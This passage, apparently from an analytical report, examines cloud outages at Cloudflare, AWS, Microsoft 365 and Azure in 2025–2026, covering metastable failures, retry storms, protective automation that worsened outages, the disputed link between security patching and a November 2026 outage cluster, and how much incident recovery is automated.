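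**Cloudflare, December 5, 2025.** Two weeks later, the difference between the versions did help. Cloudflare (2025) was increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. It released that change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, which used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

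Cloudflare's engineers had used the kill switch many times and followed the standard procedure. But nobody had ever applied it to a rule of this type, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone undetected for many years in the older traffic software, which made requests fail. Sites that accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The newer version of the software, written in another programming language, did not have the bug. Cloudflare's network in China was also unaffected.

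After the November outage, the company began work to release configuration changes as gradually as software. It believed this would have helped prevent the December outage, but the work was not finished by then.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) traces the next failure to that same repair program. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks in blocks called prefixes. Staff had been removing unwanted prefixes by hand. Since manual changes are risky, engineers wrote a task to automate the cleanup. The task should have requested only the prefixes waiting for deletion, but it left the relevant setting empty, so the server returned every prefix and the task started deleting them.

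The data in the test environment was not realistic enough to reveal the problem. Engineers had tested the steps that a customer would take, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own. The first sign of trouble came 17 minutes in, when the website of Cloudflare's public DNS service showed errors. After 50 minutes an engineer found the task and stopped it.

By that time it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes, so customers who relied on them were unreachable from the internet. At that pace it would have deleted the rest in about two and a half more hours. The slow pace saved about three quarters of the prefixes, although nobody had set it as a safeguard. Tuber and Trumic say the outage lasted six hours and seven minutes, an hour longer than their timeline shows. Most of the outage was spent restoring settings.

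This outage started from machines each correctly carrying out a valid instruction, rather than from a crash, which makes it a closer match for an AI agent's wrong action than the other four outages. Cloudflare later reported finishing the work that would have avoided the two global outages of 2025.

### Shared parts that are not software updates

Duplicate hardware can share a weakness. The London data center that lost power in October 2026 had two power lines, batteries, backup generators and two controllers to start the generators, one active and one on standby. Google Cloud reports that one power line was disconnected for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off the other. Both controllers used the same logic and sensors. The sensors were on the supply side of the open circuit breaker, so they still detected voltage on the disconnected line, and neither controller started the generators.

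Staff then tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, but the controllers blocked that too because of the same reading. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the cable fault. The standby controller would have helped if the active one had broken, but the active one was working as its programmers had configured it.

AI services also have shared parts that customers may not see. On February 27, 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that checks requests to its Gemini models. For almost two hours, customers had trouble with every Gemini model on Google's cloud, from version 2.0 to 3.0, because all of them depended on that filter. Keeping an older Gemini model as a backup for a newer one would not have helped.

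### Why providers still send some changes everywhere at once

The companies staged their software releases but had good reasons to send data and settings around the world in seconds or minutes. A kill switch has to act quickly, a list of attackers' habits goes out of date, and a quota has to be consistent across regions. Microsoft's customers expect their settings to take effect within minutes, as they do with competing services, and Microsoft planned to return close to its old speed once Food Taster was running.

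The postmortems also underrepresent the successes of staged rollouts, because when a rollout catches a bad change at the test site, there is no outage and usually no public account. The change that Azure blocked on October 7 became public only because engineers later bypassed the block. So the postmortems are good evidence of how redundant systems fail together, but not of what fraction of bad changes gets past staged rollouts.

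Changes were already a leading source of trouble a decade ago. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan et al., 2016) analyzed more than 100 high-impact failures in Google's networks and found that many happened during a management operation, such as an upgrade or a configuration change. It nevertheless argues that continual small changes can make a network more robust, provided that engineers design it to contain failures. Cloudflare's experience fits both points. Its 2025 outages came from changes, and the repairs were also changes, one of which caused the February 2026 outage.

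### Nine outages in six days

In November 2026, a run of failures raised suspicions that a single cause had hit organizations with different owners and systems. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made the news between November 12 and 17, including a nationwide halt to departing flights by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and disruption at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. By all accounts, none was a cyberattack.

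As a rough baseline, Uptime's news tally lists 122 outages for 2025, an average of two every six days. If outages occur at random at that rate, the chance of nine or more in a particular six-day period is about one in 4,000, which seems to rule out coincidence.

But people picked out those six days afterward because they were bad, so those days should be compared with the worst six days of a year. At Uptime's rate, a year has about an 8% chance of containing a six-day stretch with at least nine outages. That is unusual, but not so unusual that we need a common cause to explain it.

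The case is weaker still because Uptime and Hochstein used different criteria, and some entries on Hochstein's list are minor. Marriott had trouble with sign-ins, and the United Airlines failure lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). Reporters also had reason to cover failures they might have ignored in another week, because Microsoft's email service and the nation's flights had just stopped on consecutive days.

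The table shows how much depends on these judgments. The last column comes from a standard approximation for the busiest stretch in a random series.

| Assumption | Expected in six days | Observed | Chance for six days picked in advance | Chance of such a stretch somewhere in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uptime's 2025 rate, all nine outages | 2 | 9 | 0.02% | about 8% |
| Uptime's 2025 rate, without the three smallest | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | about 95% |
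| Twice Uptime's rate, to allow for wider reporting | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | about 98% |

The changed assumptions in the lower two rows are guesses, but under either one, a week that looked surprising would be expected nearly every year. We therefore can't tell from the number of outages whether they had a common cause, and have to look at the individual reports.

### Whether security patching was to blame

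The leading explanation is that AI has made security flaws much easier to find, so companies are installing patches faster than they can test them. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale". *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that Wall Street and NSA sources had given Congress the same explanation. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

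The organizations' own explanations offer much less support. The table combines Hochstein's list with details from Deutscher and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Organization | Date in November | Reported cause | Names security patching? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 | 12 | Two software bugs, one of them undetected for months | No |
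| FAA | 13 | Work to replace copper wire with fiber, which flooded the network with data | No |
| Workday (payroll and staff software) | 13 | Systems at a disaster recovery site wrote to live databases | No |
| Anthropic | 13 | None published | No |
| United Airlines | 16 | None published | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | No |
| NSA | 17 | A patch for flaws in PHP, a common programming language | Yes |
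| Apple | 17 | An internal update | No |
| Marriott | 17 | None published | No |

Only the NSA's outage has been explicitly linked to patching. The FAA, Workday and Microsoft gave other specific causes. Apple's update could have been a security patch, and JPMorgan's bug could have arrived with one, but neither company has said so. For the other three outages, there is no information to test the claim against.

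Even the evidence on the NSA outage is incomplete. The agency's internal network had trouble for three days, and its statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance". The link to PHP comes from Clayton, who said in a television interview that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). When an earlier article was published, it was not known whether AI or a person had found the flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). So the one outage that officials have tied to a particular patch can't yet be counted as an example of AI-driven patching.

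The officials who blamed patching also described the outages as unrelated. Clayton told lawmakers that they were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each had a distinct cause. Kerravala also judged them unrelated. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

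These positions are compatible if patching put pressure on everyone without directly causing any one failure elsewhere. If every organization doubled the number of changes it made and each change was as risky as before, outages from changes would roughly double. The outages would cluster in time, even though each had its own cause and no component failed in two places. This is a weaker claim than saying there was a common-mode failure, and it is much harder to check, because that would require figures on how many changes each organization made that month compared with quieter months. None of the nine has published them.

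Security fixes can cause outages. Cloudflare attributes both of its global outages in 2025 to changes meant to help with a security problem, and the December one began with an urgent response to a specific flaw. This makes the patching theory plausible for some of the November outages, particularly those with no published cause, but the evidence supports little more than that.

An earlier cluster of outages has even less of an explanation. AWS, Azure and Cloudflare all had major outages within a month in late 2025, and many people suspected layoffs or AI-written code. The blog post *What's with all these cloud outages?* (2025) looked for a link. Two of the outages followed an explicit change, while the AWS failure came from a timing bug of unknown age, and the post suggests that the cluster may have been a coincidence, though it finds that explanation unsatisfying.

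Copies at two different providers, such as Google and Microsoft, probably don't share a software bug, but both providers can be under pressure to make changes at the same time. The React flaw of December 2025 affected the whole industry and gave any provider with a firewall reason to change it in the same few days. If outages become more likely at both providers during such a week, the two copies will be down together more often than expected from their separate outage records, even though they have no software in common.

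## How outages spread and why recovery takes hours

A bad update or a corrupt file can start an outage but often doesn't explain why it lasts. In October 2025, AWS's engineers repaired the original fault in under three hours, but customers had trouble for almost twelve hours after that. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service stayed down long after the traffic peak that overwhelmed it had passed. To understand such outages, we need to separate the trigger, the event that starts the failure, from whatever keeps the failure going.

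### Failures that outlast their trigger

Most overloads end by themselves. A ticket seller's website that slows sharply when a concert goes on sale speeds up again once fans have bought their tickets or left. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, describes a different pattern, in which a load spike or a few machine failures reduce how much work a system gets done, and the system does not recover when the shock is over.

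Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues introduced the framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021) after reviewing a decade of experience with very large systems. They report that such failures have caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies. These failures can happen without broken hardware or a software bug. Often the root cause is a feature that engineers added to improve efficiency or reliability.

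Retries are the simplest example of how an outage spreads. If a request gets no answer, the app on the user's phone sends it again. This hides brief faults from users, but it also adds load when the service can least handle it.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and users make 800. The app waits one second for an answer, then retries up to three times. The server processes requests in order of arrival, including those the app has stopped waiting for. Now the server freezes for ten seconds.

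1. In the first second, 800 requests arrive. In the next second, 800 new requests arrive along with 800 second attempts. From the fourth second on, 3,200 arrive every second.
2. After ten seconds, 27,200 requests are waiting, which is 27 seconds of work.
3. The server starts again at full speed, but by the time it answers any request, the app has stopped waiting for that answer. The apps treat every request as failed and keep retrying, so 3,200 requests a second continue to arrive at a server that can handle 1,000.

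The freeze is over and the number of users hasn't changed, but the server is running at full capacity without successfully serving anyone. In this example, the loop continues as long as the number of user requests multiplied by the attempts per request exceeds the server's capacity.

| Attempts allowed per request | Load while every request fails | What happens after the ten-second freeze | Users' requests must fall below |
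| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no retries) | 800 a second | The backlog clears in 40 seconds | 1,000 a second (already true) |
| 2 | 1,600 a second | The service stays down | 500 a second |
| 4 | 3,200 a second | The service stays down | 250 a second |

When the apps make four attempts, restarting the server to empty its queue doesn't help, because the apps are still retrying. Within half a second of the restart, new arrivals again wait more than one second. The operator has to either turn away more than two thirds of users for a while or stop the retries.

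The size and timing of the trigger also matter. A half-second freeze at the same time of day does no lasting harm, since users still get their answers in time. A ten-second freeze at night, with 200 requests a second instead of 800, clears in about half a minute. So a service can survive the same small fault many times and then fail badly when it happens at a busy time.

The example exaggerates, because well-designed apps wait longer between attempts and some servers discard old requests. But real outages show the same pattern. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from large and small companies and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to this mechanism.

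Four out of 15 is about a quarter, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from under a tenth to over a half. The sample also includes only outages that AWS considered serious enough to write about, not small incidents that ended by themselves, so the share for all incidents is probably much lower.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty. Brooker (2021) argues that people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such problems. His point about credit is fair, but it makes the cloud companies' record look worse, because they were slow to absorb something that other fields understood.

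These failures are still hard to predict. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and small emulated services to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on one simple but realistic example. The method requires an engineer to model the service first, so it can miss a feedback loop that nobody thought to include. Bronson and colleagues described protection against unknown metastable failures as an open problem.

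### AWS, October 19 to 20, 2025

Many AWS services use the DynamoDB database to keep track of their own work. Requests to DynamoDB go through a large fleet of load balancers, machines that pass each request to a server with room for it. Callers find the load balancers through DNS records, and each region has hundreds of thousands of them. Because load balancers break and AWS keeps adding new ones, software updates the records constantly.

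AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that this software has two components, which AWS kept separate to improve availability. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists load balancers and the share of traffic for each. The DNS Enactors apply the plans by editing the records. Three Enactors run independently in three zones, so the loss of one zone can't stop the updates.

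An Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, but only once, before it starts. On October 19 the check failed to protect the records because of an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor started to apply a plan, then ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor picked one up and quickly applied it to every address.
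3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check was long out of date by then.
4. The fast Enactor finished its job with a routine cleanup, which deletes plans many generations older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that the slow Enactor had just put into force.

Deleting that plan removed every network address from the record, so clients could not find DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan. This was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which process acts first. Such a race requires at least two Enactors, so the redundancy that protected the updates against losing a zone also made the fault possible.

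At 11:48 PM Pacific time, new connections to DynamoDB in Virginia began to fail. Engineers identified the cause in 50 minutes. By 1:15 AM, temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as cached records expired.

The trigger was gone at this point, but the outage had almost twelve hours left to run.

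**The lease backlog.** AWS rents out machines through a service called EC2. A control program keeps a lease on each physical server, which records that the program is in charge of it. The program renews these leases by checking in with each server every few minutes, and the check needs DynamoDB. During the outage, customers' running machines were unaffected, but the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new machine on a server without a lease.

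When DynamoDB returned, the control program tried to renew so many leases across the region that the renewals timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another renewal to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It is the retry loop from the example above, with lease renewals in place of users' requests.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several fixes, then at 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM, three hours after the DNS repair. This was a clear case of a metastable failure, because the lease system could not make progress even after DynamoDB had recovered.

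A new machine also needs network settings before it can communicate. Another program sends these out, and its updates had piled up while the lease system was stuck. Customers could now start machines, but many had no working connection. The delays lasted until 10:36 AM.

The Network Load Balancer, a service that customers use to spread traffic over their machines, regularly checks that its parts are working and removes any that fail. From 5:30 AM, it was putting new machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Checks on these machines failed and then passed, so the system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. The extra activity slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole zones' worth of load balancer capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too little capacity.

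AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, 82 minutes after it began. At 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic failover, which returned all the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM.

Other automation made things worse for individual services. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lost some of its internal machines when failed health checks triggered their termination, and the EC2 problems made them hard to replace. Redshift, a data warehouse, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It could not get new machines, so some clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries.

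AWS's support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

The failure had some effects outside Virginia, although Gartner stated that it stayed entirely within the region. Until 1:20 AM, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with a common type of login, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia lagged.

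Published figures for the length of the outage vary because its parts ended at different times. AWS's timestamps settle the matter:

| What was impaired | From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DynamoDB | 11:48 PM, October 19 | 2:40 AM, October 20 | 2 h 52 min |
| Network Load Balancer | 5:30 AM, October 20 | 2:09 PM, October 20 | 8 h 39 min |
| Starting new EC2 machines | 11:48 PM, October 19 | 1:50 PM, October 20 | 14 h 2 min |
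| The event as AWS defines it | 11:48 PM, October 19 | 2:20 PM, October 20 | 14 h 32 min |
| The last Redshift clusters | 11:47 PM, October 19 | 4:05 AM, October 21 | 28 h 18 min |

The best single figure for the outage's length is 14 hours 32 minutes, which Coyer and Alafriz round up to 15 hours. Using the exact length does not change the earlier estimate of 99.83% availability for a region in a year with one such outage.

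### Microsoft 365, November 12 to 13, 2026

Every connection to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, passes through a group of servers called the network gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix on those servers, and they ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The fix contained a latent defect that, according to Microsoft's final report on the outage, dated November 20, was specific to a configuration Exchange Online uses and did not exist in the standard version of Windows.

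Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) quotes a statement in which Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, described the defect as lock contention. A software lock lets only one processor core at a time change a piece of shared data, while the others wait. Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they ran on less powerful servers with fewer cores.

Testing on a small server, however extensive, can't reveal a lock limit that only a larger server reaches. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes one millisecond of a core's time and holds the lock for 0.02 milliseconds of that. The lock can then handle at most 50,000 requests a second, however many cores there are. A test server with 16 cores can process only 16,000 requests a second, so the lock is free about two thirds of the time and the test passes. A production server with 64 cores could otherwise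 process 64,000 requests a second, but the lock limits it to 50,000.

The defect did nothing until three conditions coincided on November 12:

- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
- About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved automatically from its own gateway to the one that Exchange uses. Office Watch describes this as a routine move.
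- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

Office Watch's summary of Microsoft's preliminary report attributes the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, while Microsoft's final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The outage would have unfolded the same way in either case, but the lesson is different because a company can postpone maintenance, but not a fault, when extra traffic arrives. Microsoft considers all three conditions together to be within normal operating limits and blames the defect for the failure.

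If total traffic is constant and 14% of servers are missing, each of the others carries about 16% more than its usual share. Some of the remaining servers then locked up, and the gateway automatically sent their traffic to the servers that were still working, which made those more likely to lock up too. This is a cascade, in which the load from one failed part overwhelms the next. With half the servers gone, the rest carry twice their usual share, and with 80% gone, five times. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

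Infoblox's article tracks the spread using traffic data that Kentik, a network-monitoring company, collected from many broadband providers. Traffic to Exchange collapsed in Santiago and Chicago at about 17:34 UTC, in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes, and in London, Brazil and India by 17:52. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage affected 74 countries.

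Microsoft partitions its network to contain regional failures, but the failure spread across partitions, and the preliminary report did not explain why. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive moved to other gateways, and their traffic followed its normal daily pattern throughout. Exchange was too large to move, so it had to stay on the failing servers.

By late evening in the United States, peak traffic was over and Teams was no longer using the gateway, so two of the three conditions that triggered the outage were gone. Exchange was still down almost everywhere because email programs on computers and phones kept trying to reconnect, and the waiting traffic overwhelmed each server when engineers restarted it. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the normal level for the time of day, while responses stayed about 73% below normal.

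The 68% increase was much smaller than the fourfold increase in the retry example, but few servers were left to absorb it. If a fifth of the servers were working, each would have faced more than eight times its usual load. The need to spread this load may be why Microsoft eventually restored servers in very large batches, sometimes more than half of a region at a time. When more servers return together, each takes a smaller share of the waiting traffic.

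Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure. The label fits this outage less well than it fits AWS's lease system, because the July defect was still in the software when the early restarts failed. Some of the restarted servers may have locked up because of the defect, under loads they could otherwise have handled. The retries clearly prolonged the outage, but the published data don't show whether they could have sustained it without the defect.

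Rolling back to the previous version, the usual remedy for a bad update, did not help here. Automatic tools do this well when trouble starts soon after a change, because the likely cause is obvious. But this software had run well for over three months, and the most recent changes were ordinary shifts in traffic and capacity. According to Office Watch, Microsoft's standard undo tools were of no use against a change that old. Rollback also failed in the Azure outage of October 2025, but there it failed because the saved "last known good" copy was itself bad.

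Engineers eventually fixed the outage with a kind of rollback, returning the faulty code to its earlier working state, but they first had to find out which code was at fault. Microsoft's automated recovery tools were not built to handle most servers being unresponsive at once. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's public messages from that night. In one of them, Microsoft admitted that its actions so far had not brought the relief it expected. It said engineers would try isolating some of the servers, restarting them, letting traffic back in and seeing whether they remained stable.

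Another message, posted while customers were still waiting for service, gave the cause as an issue during an earlier network capacity upgrade, which a recent network change had exposed. That explanation does not obviously match the July Windows fix that Microsoft described two days later. Early explanations of an outage are often incomplete, which is a reason to prefer final reports when classifying causes.

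Engineers began installing the fix at 7:20 AM UTC on November 13, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe. Infoblox's data show traffic returning from about 11:20, and webmail was back to normal worldwide by 2:17 PM. The impact ended at 4:10 PM, according to the final report as described in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 4:15 AM on November 14, after more monitoring and after clearing the email backlog.

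The official outage length of 23 hours 50 minutes is counted from 4:20 PM UTC on November 12, 75 minutes before traffic collapsed in Infoblox's data. Many customers lost less time than that. In the traffic data, the first wave of recovery came about 17 hours 45 minutes after the collapse, and Redmond was without email for nearly 18 hours. A customer who lost 17 hours 45 minutes and had no other downtime that year would have 99.80% availability, compared with 99.73% for one who lost the full official period.

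Some effects of the Outlook outage lasted after the servers recovered, and an availability percentage does not include them. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received failure notices. The final report thus corrected Office Watch's November 16 statement that no email was lost. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious messages after delivery, so some of those messages may have remained in inboxes longer than usual.

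### Where the hours went

Someone has to detect an outage, diagnose it, stop the harm and clear the resulting backlog of work. The table divides the two outages into these four phases, using the providers' own timestamps where they exist.

| Phase | AWS, October 2025 | Microsoft 365, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | No time published; AWS says its teams engaged "immediately" | No time published; first notice to customers came about 20 minutes after widespread impact |
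| Diagnose | 50 minutes | Up to 15 hours, including detection, failed repairs and preparing the fix |
| Stop the harm | 1 h 47 min, to restore the DNS records | 8 h 50 min, from the start of the fix to the end of the impact |
| Clear the backlog | 11 h 55 min, and 25 h 40 min for the last Redshift clusters | 12 h 5 min, including monitoring |
| Total | 14 h 32 min | 23 h 50 min, or 35 h 55 min with the last phase |

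The boundaries between phases are rough. Microsoft was clearing queued connections while it installed the fix, so some of the 8 hours 50 minutes was spent on that backlog. AWS's last phase contains several smaller outages, each of which had to be detected and diagnosed. The health check problem alone went undetected for 82 minutes and then took another 2 hours 44 minutes to fix.

Noticing the outage was not the main problem for either AWS or Microsoft. If AWS had known the cause at the moment of failure and everything else had taken as long as it did, the event would still have lasted 13 hours 42 minutes. About 82% of the AWS outage came after the DNS repair. At Microsoft, the longest phase was the search for a remedy. The two outages looked similar to customers, but better diagnosis would have helped Microsoft far more directly than AWS.

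That calculation for AWS may understate the value of speed, however. The server leases expired gradually during the two and a half hours when DynamoDB was unreachable. A repair within half an hour would have left fewer leases to renew, perhaps few enough for the control program to finish the renewals before they timed out. In that case AWS would have avoided the lease collapse, the backlog of network settings and the faulty health checks, and therefore most of the day's disruption. AWS has not published how many leases had expired at each point, so we don't know where the threshold was. But any system that can enter a metastable state has such a threshold, and a repair made before it shortens the outage much more than the same repair made after it.

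The phases may also help explain Talluri and colleagues' finding that the median failure is no shorter than it was 20 years ago. Better monitoring shortens detection, but if detection was already a small part of the total, even a large improvement would barely change how long outages last. This is a guess, because the finding covers ordinary failures and the two cases here are extreme.

Recovery also takes time because engineers deliberately restore service slowly. AWS kept limits on customers' requests for hours after the leases were back, and began relaxing them at 11:23 AM. Microsoft restored service gradually and checked stability at each stage, which it acknowledged took longer. Both companies had seen restored systems collapse again under waiting traffic. Letting everyone back at once risks repeating the outage, so some of the lost hours went toward preventing a second one.

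### When protective automation makes things worse

In both outages, software that engineers had built to protect the service spread or prolonged the failure.

| Automation | What it normally does | What it did in the outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS's three DNS Enactors | Keep addresses up to date if a zone fails | Raced each other and emptied DynamoDB's record |
| AWS's health checks and failover | Remove broken equipment | Removed working equipment |
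| Redshift's replacement of machines | Renews machines with expired credentials | Left clusters unusable while waiting for new machines |
| Microsoft's traffic rerouting | Moves users away from failed servers | Overloaded the servers that still worked |
| Email programs' retries | Hide brief faults from users | Overwhelmed servers as they restarted |

Health checks and rerouting assume that servers fail independently, as does the calculation for independent copies. When one server out of a hundred fails, moving its traffic adds about 1% to the load on each of the others, and users don't notice. But if the server failed because of something that affects all hundred, such as a defect triggered by heavy load, moving its traffic makes the next failure more likely. A check that looks at each server separately can't distinguish the two cases, because the first server to fail in a cascade looks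 like any other failed server.

Postmortems leave out the automation's successes, just as they leave out those of staged rollouts, so it would be wrong to conclude from this that the automation does more harm than good. Azure has about 40 fiber cuts a day, or about 14,600 a year, and most go unnoticed. Fiber cuts involve a different kind of rerouting from the one in the email gateway, but the gateway's rerouting has also worked. Before the outage on November 12, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was missing, but customers still had service because traffic was going to the remaining servers. Without rerouting, roughly one connection in seven might have failed.

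We can estimate how often automatic rerouting must succeed to prevent more downtime than it causes. Suppose that it causes one outage like this every ten years, so that the average customer loses the 143 minutes a year calculated earlier. Suppose also that, without it, engineers would need 30 minutes to redirect traffic by hand each time 14% of the servers failed. The average customer would lose about four minutes in each such failure, so rerouting would reduce total downtime if it handled more than 34 of them a year, or about three a month.

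If a typical event affects only 1% of the servers, the break-even point rises to about 480 events a year, or more than one a day. A very large network may well have that many, but Microsoft doesn't publish the number. The result also depends on the assumed rate of one disaster every ten years, which is based on a single event. A worldwide outage that stops hospitals and governments at the same moment probably does more damage than the same minutes of downtime spread over many small faults.

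AWS's engineers, who know the unpublished numbers, have kept the automation. AWS turned its load balancer failover back on the same afternoon and is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide only until it had fixed the race condition and added protection against incorrect plans.

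## What people do in recovery and how much of it AI can do

Engineers at AWS and Microsoft ended their outages partly by overriding or replacing software that had failed to protect the service. An AI agent without human fallback would have to do that work itself. Incident studies suggest roughly how often cloud repairs need a person, but they cover only incidents serious enough for someone to write up.

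### How many repairs are automatic

Gunawi and colleagues found a stated repair for only 24% of their 597 outages. The most common repairs were fixing hardware and fixing software, at 22% each, followed by restoring data (14%), adding resources (10%) and returning to an older version of the software (8%). In another 12%, the operators could only wait for a different service to recover. These figures don't show what share of repairs is automatic, because the study counts only what staff did by hand.

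*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, uses Microsoft's internal records to study severe incidents in Teams. Satarin's slides on the study (2023), which have the same title, list how 152 of them ended. Engineers rolled back a change in 22.4% of these incidents and changed the infrastructure, for example by adding servers, in 21.1%. They fixed faulty code in only 7.9%, and another 7.9% were transient.

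Nearly 80% of the 152 incidents in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues) ended without anyone correcting code or a configuration. (The slides apply this figure only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs, but their arithmetic shows that it covers all 152.) Similarly, an older study of Azure, *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu and colleagues, 2019), found that engineers resolved 56% of incidents caused by software bugs without patching the faulty code. Engineers usually stop the harm first and repair the defect later, which is encouraging for automation because a rollback is much easier to automate than a new fix.

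Manual work also causes much of the delay. In 30% of the Teams incidents, engineers already knew the cause but lost time to poor documentation, slow deployment or manual steps. A complex cause delayed the repair in only 7%.

The newest figures come from *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma et al., 2026), which examined 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Monitoring software detected 74% of them before any customer reported a problem, but a far smaller share were repaired automatically.

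| What ended the incident | Share of 156 incidents | Who or what acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 48% | A person confirmed that none was needed |
| New code or configuration | 28% | People |
| More capacity | 10% | People |
| Restart | 9% | Partly automatic |
| Rerouting traffic | 4% | Partly automatic |
| Deleting a faulty deployment | Under 1% | People |

If the partly automatic repairs would have worked without human help, about 60% of these incidents might have ended even with nobody on duty. In the other 40% or so, a person had to change something.

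The share of incidents that needed no repair is much higher here than in the Teams study, whose method may explain some of the gap. The Teams study excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem, and engineers have little reason to write a full postmortem about a fault that went away on its own.

Monitoring missed about a third of the incidents that most needed people, those requiring new code or configuration, compared with a fifth of those that required no change. The median recovery took six to eight hours, depending on the month, and in May a quarter of recoveries took more than 49 hours.

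Software can take over a repair once people understand the fault. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a mechanism that Microsoft introduced to keep long-running connections alive. One customer's timeout errors then fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have helped.

### What engineers added in three Azure outages

On July 23, 2026, a repair intended for one optical device cut Azure's West US region off from outside networks for about five hours. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's review and counts seven contributing factors. A defect expanded the repair to every device of that kind connecting one data center to the wider network. A safety check approved the work because it examined each device separately, not the effect of disconnecting all of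 them. Software detected the failure and tried repeatedly to undo it, but the software needed the network connection that the repair had cut.

Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but did not connect the outage to the repair, because the links looked healthy and the repair had never got past its preparatory steps. According to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage*, they began a rollback three hours after the failure, finished it in 41 minutes and had every service back 75 minutes later. The rollback was a standard fix that software had already attempted, and engineers spent most of the delay working out what to undo.

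Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes the next two outages. On September 29, an update to an internal service in Sweden cleared its stored data at the busiest time of day, and traffic to a second service rose to about 20 times the normal level. The second service's servers ran out of network connections and could not reach their database. An automatic health check classified them as broken and restarted them, which left fewer to handle the load.

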